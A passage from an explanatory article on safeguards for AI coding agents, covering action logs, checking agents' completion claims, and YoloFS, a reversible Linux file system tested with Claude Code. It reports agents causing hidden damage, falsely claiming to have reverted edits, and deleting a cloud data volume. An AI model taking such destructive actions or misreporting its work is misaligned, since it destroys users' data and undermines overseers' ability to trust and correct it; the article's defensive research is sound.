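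Logs, Google's third control, help people discover damage that the agent did not mention and find its cause, but they do not prevent damage by themselves. A log of commands alone may not be enough, since `python3 setup.py` is as uninformative in a log as in an approval request. Recording which files each command changed would help more. Al Hasan and Biswas also suggest accepting an agent's claim to have finished only when evidence supports it, such as a list of changes or a check of the system's current state. This would catch a false claim that the agent had reverted an edit, but it would not prevent the edit.

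### A file system that can undo an agent's work

Google's three controls do not include a way to reverse an action. Zhong and colleagues propose to build one into the file system, the part of the computer that stores and retrieves files. Their system, YoloFS, runs on Linux and works in four stages:

1. The agent runs a command. YoloFS saves the resulting changes separately and leaves the original files alone. To the agent, the changes appear to have happened.
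2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted.
3. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach.
4. At the end, the user reviews all the remaining changes and either applies them to the real files or discards them. The agent cannot do this itself.

Take the three files from the Gemini CLI example, and suppose a Linux agent moves them one at a time into an "archive" folder that doesn't exist:

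| Command | What the agent sees | The real files |
|---|---|---|
| Move `notes.txt` | A file called "archive" that contains the notes | All three unchanged |
| Move `budget.csv` | "archive" now contains the budget, and the notes are gone | All three unchanged |
| Move `photo.jpg` | "archive" now contains the photo, and the budget is gone too | All three unchanged |

The list after the second move should show that the agent replaced an existing file. Even if the agent ignored the list, the user could discard the changes at the end and keep all three files.

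YoloFS does this without copying the whole disk. It keeps a table that records whether the current contents of each changed path are in a saved copy, at the original location or nowhere. Moving a file only changes the table. YoloFS copies a file when a program opens it for editing, and makes a new copy if the agent edits it again after a snapshot, so the earlier version remains available.

Restoring a snapshot can't undo the reading of a file, because the model may already have sent its contents elsewhere. YoloFS therefore controls access beforehand. A user can allow or forbid access to a folder, make it read-only, or have YoloFS prompt for permission when a program first tries to open it. The rule applies whichever command the agent uses.

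Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 small projects in which a routine command also did hidden damage. For example, a program meant to tidy the code's layout also deleted the code's documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 projects and stopped to ask the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in 8 projects but considered the changes normal in the other 3. In one of those 3, a script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original, which Claude Code took to be part of publishing the software.

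In those 3 projects the real files were still intact, and the researchers count this as preventing harm in all 11. Their count assumes the user would have spotted the problem in the final review. A list of changed files is easier to judge than a command, and the user sees it once instead of hundreds of times. But a long session can change thousands of files, and a person who approves commands without reading them may do the same with the list. Each project also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion was easy to see.

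YoloFS added little overhead. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and the average number of requests to the user fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Reading and writing files took about as long as usual. In a larger test with the Linux source code, the only noticeable delay was the 3.5 seconds it took to apply changes to more than 100,000 files at the end.

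YoloFS holds back only changes to files. It can't recall an email, cancel a payment or restore a database on another company's server. It would probably not have saved PocketOS's data, because the agent deleted the volume by sending a request to Railway. YoloFS also lets an agent read everything in its project by default, so it would have prompted for permission to read the file with the token only if that file was outside the project or Crane had set a rule for it.

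Zhong and colleagues suggest that other systems could also show an agent's changes, make them reversible and block those that cannot be reversed. The service that receives the request would have to provide these safeguards, as Railway did when it extended its 48-hour delay to deletions by programs. A mail service could hold an agent's messages for a few minutes, but once it had delivered the budget to the wrong Mike, nothing on the sender's computer could undo the delivery.
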